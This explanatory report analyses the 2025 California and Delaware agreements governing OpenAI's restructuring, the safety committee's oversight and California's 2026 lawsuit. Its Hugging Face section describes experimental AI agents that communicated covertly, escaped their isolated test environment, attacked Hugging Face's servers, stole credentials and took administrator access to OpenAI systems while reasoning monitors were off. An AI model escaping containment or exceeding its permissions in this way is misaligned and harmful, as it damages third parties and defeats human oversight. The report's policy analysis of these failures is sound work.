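The 21-day rule covers a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the rights attached to the nonprofit's controlling shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start until OpenAI's notice includes all the material facts. A complete notice that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday counts only from the next business day.

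Three weeks would give Bonta time to ask a court to intervene, but little time to analyse a complicated merger. The agreement refers to the attorney general "making the determination" without specifying what he can determine. He would probably have to use his existing powers under charity law to block a change.

The committee's protection is less clear. OpenAI promised that the committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, but also promised advance notice of any material change to that authority. If the nonprofit's board weakened the committee, OpenAI could argue that it only had to give notice. Bonta could reply that the first promise ruled out the change.

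The agreement does not require an outside auditor to check that the committee works. The attorney general can hire an expert at OpenAI's expense to study a change of control, but not to find out whether the committee read a safety report. Almost all the evidence about everyday compliance therefore comes from OpenAI, unless the attorney general uses powers he already had, such as subpoenas.

### Delaware's version

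Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025, after a review of more than a year. Her office had hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. As in California, the main commitments are that the nonprofit keeps control, directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues, and the safety committee can halt releases.

Not For Private Gain counted 20 commitments in the California agreement and found counterparts to 18 of them in Delaware's statement. The other two concern the headquarters and charitable assets in California. Delaware also doesn't require notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters out of California.

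Having a second attorney general involved makes the commitments harder to neglect, since Jennings could act if Bonta's successor lost interest. She may also be better placed to challenge directors who fail in their duties, because those duties arise under Delaware law. But it is about as hard for her as for Bonta to find out what happened inside the company.

### What counts as safety

Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's announcement defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly described how it interprets the phrase either. The contract that gives the committee its approval right might contain a definition, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

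Some decisions are easy to classify, as the examples below show.

| Decision | Does the mission-only rule apply? |
|---|---|
| **Releasing a model that may help hackers** | Yes |
| **Testing such a model inside the company** | Probably, since the committee oversees development too |
| **Cutting the staff who monitor tests** | Arguably, but OpenAI could call it a budget decision |
| **Selling models to the military** | Arguably, depending on the use |
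| **Changing the price of a subscription** | Probably not |

The uncertain cases matter because OpenAI could avoid the rule by treating a safety decision as a commercial one. For example, Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. An answer would show roughly which decisions the company treats as safety decisions.

Even when the rule clearly applies, directors can consider only the mission without putting safety first. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who believes this could vote to release a risky model without considering money, and a court would struggle to distinguish that director from one who was motivated by money but gave the same explanation.

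The rule still has some force. Board minutes showing that the board had skipped a safety test to meet a revenue target would be strong evidence of a breach. The rule should also reassure directors who want to delay a release, because stockholders would find it harder to complain that the directors had sacrificed profits.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The agreement required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early, on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety.

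California's wording leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment met the requirement. It calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano wouldn't qualify. But Delaware's announcement requires only that two directors not serve on the company's board, and even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

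The appointment leaves most of the overlap in place, so nine people have duties to both the nonprofit and the company when the two negotiate the contract that gives the committee its power. Only Kolter and Christiano could serve on the committee without also sitting on the company's board, so any third member would be approving or rejecting the plans of a company they help run.

Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their duties, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain noted that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras about two months after the agreement, when Sam Altman,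 OpenAI president Greg Brockman and one other director held personal stakes in Cerebras.

These ties don't prove that money influenced any decision about safety. Directors who sit on both boards may learn about problems sooner than outsiders would, but they also have a personal or business reason to keep the company growing.

### Evidence that the committee has acted

The best public evidence about the committee came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript from May 2026, in which Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

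The sworn testimony is better evidence than a press release, and it shows that the committee has done more than approve whatever the company wanted. However, the published extracts don't identify the models or explain what changed before their release. Some of the delays may not have resulted from the agreement, because the committee had held its authority since September 2024. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean it takes the committee seriously, or that the committee asked for little.

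This information became public only through an unrelated trial, although OpenAI could have put it in a public report. The company had not published its first annual report when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in early September 2026. OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so the report was not due until about the end of October 2026. The September review therefore doesn't show a breach or establish whether OpenAI met the deadline.

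The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI might be able to publish it on time, fill it with examples of grants and scientific discoveries, and reveal little about safety. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover eight topics, including how the committee has used its power, when it learned of incidents and what staff it has.

In its scorecard, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 commitments and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because it had no public evidence either way. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources the company must provide to the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. It judged one of the other four partly met and one uncertain, and the remaining two were not yet due.

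The group based its rating for resources on the fact that it could find no staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee consists of part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". But the agreement gives the nonprofit more than a grantmaking role, since the nonprofit's committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

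### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened at a stage the committee's release reviews would not cover, because OpenAI was still evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models. The AI agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures and news reports. The agents were leaving messages for one another on an improvised board by May 12. An OpenAI team noticed this in May but didn't understand its significance. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping the test "was not required".

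On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the message board, and resumed the hacking tests three days later. The agents found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. Over a weekend, they took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

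OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible for the attack, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests.

At least two choices in this sequence, carrying on after June 27 and restarting after the crash, look like safety decisions. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could probably have stopped the tests. But there is no public evidence that anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

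The agreement may not have entitled Kolter to hear about the warnings in time. It gives him the information that goes to the company's board, so it wouldn't have helped him if employees didn't tell the board. The committee may have wider rights under the 2024 resolution that created its authority, but the resolution isn't public.

The committee's best-documented power is over releases, and OpenAI hadn't released the experimental models. Its part-time directors also can't supervise engineers who restart a test three days after a crash unless someone is required to notify them. A narrow addition to the agreement could fix this by requiring OpenAI to tell the committee within 24 hours whenever a model escapes its test environment, and to keep the test stopped until the committee approves a restart. OpenAI could still run its other tests as it liked.

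The incident doesn't by itself prove a breach. The directors could have considered only the mission and still misjudged the danger, or the decisions may never have reached them. An investigator would need the company's internal messages and board papers to find out what happened.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation and issued a subpoena in September 2026. On November 16, he sued the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco Superior Court, the court the agreement names for disputes.

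California makes two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning that they harm a community or a considerable number of people.

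Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 agreement. The opening paragraphs of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* don't mention the agreement, though the state may cite it later as evidence. Bonta may have found the other laws easier to use because he can prove that OpenAI misled the public by comparing its statements with what it did, while proving a breach of the mission-only rule would require showing what directors had considered.

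No court has yet ruled on the case, and the allegations vary in how much support they have outside the complaint.

| | What supports it | What remains in dispute or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face** | OpenAI's own disclosures and an outside investigation | Whether OpenAI broke the law |
| **OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing** | The complaint, which attributes the figure to OpenAI | How serious each incident was |
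| **OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed** | Warning signs in the weeks before the attack | What the company understood at the time |
| **OpenAI obstructed the investigation** | The state's account of OpenAI's replies to its subpoenas | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these incidents were losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

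OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

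He has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organizations' systems without permission. That would make it less fair to attribute the problem to one company's culture. But it wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it had told the public that its tests were strictly controlled when they weren't.

The state wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations each by the nonprofit and the company, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. An order that changed how it tests models could cost the company far more.

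The dispute over information also bears on how useful the 2025 agreement has been. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, neither the agreement's regular meetings nor the subpoenas gave the state the information it needed. Nobody outside has published what the two sides discussed at those meetings, including whether they covered the agents' behaviour before July.

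### What each side thinks the agreement achieved

When he announced the deal, Bonta said his office had secured concessions ensuring that charitable assets would serve their purpose and that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". The two attorneys general achieved a lot compared with OpenAI's original plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost its oversight of the business. The nonprofit instead kept the power to choose the company's directors and halt its releases.

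Critics judge the deal against OpenAI's previous structure. Not For Private Gain called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it considers the mission-only rule the most important thing the attorneys general saved. *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It argues that it was unrealistic to expect directors with duties to investors to put the mission first.

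In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organizations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. He could not cancel it without OpenAI's agreement. He would have a better argument if the trial had revealed material facts that OpenAI withheld during his review.

Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review, is also one of the lawyers behind the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups brought against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on November 12. His group's criticisms of the agreement are still easy to check, because they are mostly based on its text and on what OpenAI has not disclosed.

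Bonta's lawsuit casts doubt on his original assessment. A year after announcing that OpenAI would prioritize safety, he accused it of having a culture that put growth and rapid development first. If he proves this, the agreement will have preserved the nonprofit's formal powers without changing how the company behaved. Winning the case would not show that OpenAI kept the agreement, because a company can break a promise about how its directors make decisions without creating a public nuisance or misleading anyone.
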